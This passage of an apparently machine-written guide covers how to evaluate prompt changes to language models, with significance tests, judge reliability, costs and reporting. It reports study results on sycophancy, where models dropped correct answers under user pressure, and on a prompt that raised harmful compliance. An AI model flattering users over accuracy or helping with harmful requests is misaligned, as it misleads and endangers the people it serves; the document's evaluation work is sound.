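The intervention passes the accuracy check. Suppose that, of the 1,000 questions, the old version got 22 right that the new one missed, and the new one got 18 right that the old one missed. Accuracy then fell by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.2, so the true loss is unlikely to exceed 1.6 points.

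Harmful compliance rose by 2.3 percentage points, which is over the limit. With the new prompt, the model helped with eight harmful requests that it had refused before, and refused one that it had helped with. If the prompt made no difference, each of these nine changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine tosses, one has no heads and nine have a single head, and the same number are as uneven in the other direction:

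2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 512 ≈ 0.04

This is the exact McNemar test. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 2 of 300 with 9 of 300 would give a p-value of about 0.06.

A *p*-value of 0.04 is not overwhelming evidence, because a developer who runs four independent safety tests has about a 15% chance of getting at least one result this extreme by luck. The next step is to read the eight new failures for a common cause and repeat the test on fresh requests. Until then the prompt should stay off, because the evidence that it helps is weaker than the evidence that it does harm.

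### Prompt B

Prompt B's raw win rate is five points lower than A's, but it barely changes across the checks. The answers are about as long as before, so the regression has little length effect to remove. The second judge and the human raters both prefer the new answers, and both intervals exclude 50%.

The accuracy and safety results show only that any harm is small. If the two versions differ on 40 questions, 20 in each direction, accuracy could still have fallen by 1.2 points. The same two harmful requests succeeded both times, and with no new failures among the other 298, the true rate of new failures could still be about 1%. Both figures are within the limits, so the developer can switch B on and say that people prefer its answers when they first read them. The results don't support saying that B makes the model more accurate or safer.

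### The order of checks

Human verdicts cost far more than automated ones. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) puts the approximate cost of judging 1,000 items at $1,000 or more with human raters, $10–50 with an LLM judge, and one cent with an exact-match program. Actual costs vary widely. Han and Kim spent about $157 on judging for their whole study. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a short TikTok comment cost about 8 cents with people and a tenth of a cent with GPT-5.2. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 human assessments of professional work and valued the raters' time at $48,500, or about $16 per assessment.

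The table uses Commey's ranges and assumes 500 prompts judged in both orders. It leaves out the cost of generating the answers.

| Step | Check | Rough cost | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placebo prompt, and a plain request for longer answers | $10–50 each | A similar prompt or extra length would have done as well |
| 2 | Unchanged rerun of the judge, then the regression | $10–50 | The gain came from the judge's noise or from surface features |
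| 3 | Second judge on the saved answers | $10–50 | The first judge has an unusual preference |
| 4 | Accuracy and safety tests | Cents if a program marks them, $10–50 per 1,000 answers if a model does | The new answers are much less accurate or safe |
| 5 | Human raters, 600 pairs | $600 for crowd-workers, about $9,500 at *JudgmentBench*'s rate | Only models prefer the new answers |

A small trial run should come before all of these, as NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises. NAAIMES is an international network for AI evaluation whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A trial can expose bugs before they become expensive, and sometimes a bad prompt. When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B passed only 9 of 30 tests of answers based on retrieved documents, down from 26. If a program can mark the task, a test of this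 kind costs almost nothing and can go first.

The developer can stop as soon as an intervention fails a check that no later result could outweigh. Good results never justify stopping early, because each pass rules out only one explanation. If a placebo does as well as the real prompt at step 1, the developer should drop the elaborate version and test the simplest prompt that works. Prompt A missed its pass mark at step 2, but the regression may have removed some real quality, so continuing with the other cheap checks was reasonable. After the safety result at step 4, there was no reason to pay for 200 human verdicts.

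A flat judge score is a weaker reason to stop, because the judge may not detect the improvement. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring user engagement. Live experiments decide whether a change goes ahead, but each takes several days and a share of the traffic. A quick offline score can help choose which changes to try first, but only if someone has measured how well it predicts the live results. The paper tested this by freezing the scoring method and applying it to later experiments. A developer who often tests prompts can do the same by recording each gain in the judge's score next to the result of the human evaluation that followed.

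The order of the tests should depend on the intervention's purpose. If it is meant to improve safety, the developer should measure harmful compliance and over-refusal first. A judge asked which answer is more helpful may mark down a correct refusal, so a win rate below 50% on harmful requests isn't a failure. The developer should run the preference tests on harmless requests, to see what ordinary users lose. If the intervention is meant to make the model warmer or more supportive, the sycophancy test should come first.

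People should also rate outputs before the judge does when nobody knows whether the judge works in the users' language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that many relied on a single judge, which several never checked against people or known answers. In one of the reviewed studies, from 2024, GPT-4 agreed very little with human raters in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. For such languages, fluent speakers should label a hundred pairs before any large run with a judge.

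### When the results conflict

If the judge's score rises but people show no preference, the conclusion depends on the interval around the human preference rate. For Prompt A, that interval excludes the judge's figure, so the judge overstated the gain. If the interval had included both the judge's figure and 50%, the developer could claim only that the judge prefers the new answers.

People can also prefer a version that is less accurate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no added system prompt, one was prompted to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. Each version answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then a simulated user pushed for a different answer. Accuracy under this pressure was 81.9% with the accuracy prompt,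 59.6% with no added prompt and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic one.

They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 people use one for feedback on emails they had written. Users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the version with no prompt. A developer who looked only at these ratings would remove the accuracy prompt and lose 22 points of accuracy under pressure.

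However, the policy questions had no correct answers, so those users had little chance to notice that the version was more accurate. They may have disliked its manner, which gentler wording could improve. The two sycophantic prompts didn't earn significantly better ratings than no prompt, so more flattery doesn't reliably please users either.

It helps to ask raters why they chose an answer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If people like the new answers for reasons like feeling understood, and accuracy has fallen by more than the limit, the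 intervention fails. A developer may set a looser limit for a brainstorming tool than for a medical one, but has to set it before seeing the results.

When two judges disagree, averaging their results hides the disagreement. Han and Kim suggest labelling a small set of examples by hand to find out which judge suits the task. The most informative pairs to label are those on which the judges gave opposite verdicts. If one judge gives 53% and the other 48%, the best summary is that there is no clear difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can make the worse one look better.

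A judge can also miss an improvement that people would notice. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by reversing a condition in a program. A model then revised each altered answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions. The table covers only the cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the error and the other did not, so the judge should always have chosen the one with feedback.

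| Model revising the answers | Planted errors: correct choice | Real users' complaints: correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. In both columns, a model decided whether each revision had fixed the fault, and it agreed well with human checks on the planted errors (kappa = 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). Even with planted errors, the judge failed to choose the corrected answer in nearly half of the cases that came from the stronger model.

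If people prefer the new answers and the judge doesn't, the developer should check directly whether the new answers fix more faults. If they do, the human result deserves more weight than the judge's. If they don't, people may be responding to flattery, and the sycophancy test can help show whether they are.

### What to publish

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) followed two older medical reporting guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, and found that neither has an item for automated judges. More specific guidance has appeared since 2025. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a judge's score with human labels and give an interval for the result. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge, covering its purpose, criteria, set-up, testing and possible harms. The NAAIMES guidance builds on a US government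 draft, which NIST opened for comment until March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result, but this split needs adjusting for cheap interventions. With 500 prompts, it leaves 100 to 150 for the final run and a margin of error of eight to ten points, which is too wide to detect most of the gains discussed here. NAAIMES notes that the number of items usually matters more than the percentage, so the developer should first work out how many items the final test needs and tune on the rest.

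A report on an intervention should include:

- Every answer with and without the intervention, and every verdict. If privacy rules out publishing the text, prompt identifiers and verdicts still let others recalculate the totals.
- The judge's exact version, the date of use, its settings and its full instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that some studies say only "ChatGPT", and that providers can change or withdraw a model without notice.
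- The rule for turning verdicts into wins, and the number of verdicts the program couldn't read. Yang, Hou and Yang also want to know what the program did with the unreadable ones.
- The average length and formatting counts of both sets of answers, with the raw win rate next to the adjusted one.
- The results of an unchanged rerun and of a few other judge set-ups chosen in advance. For each, Yorke recommends giving both the change in the total and the share of prompts whose outcome changed.
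- The margin of error for each result, and whether it covers the choice of prompts, the judge's noise or both.
- Every variant tried, including the discarded ones, and which prompts and judge the developer used to choose the winner.
- The pass marks, the date on which the developer set them, and any later changes.

Han and Kim's study is a good example of the last item. Besides dropping a judge, they changed how they calculated a majority vote after finalizing their plan, and they published both changes along with what they had already seen when they made them.
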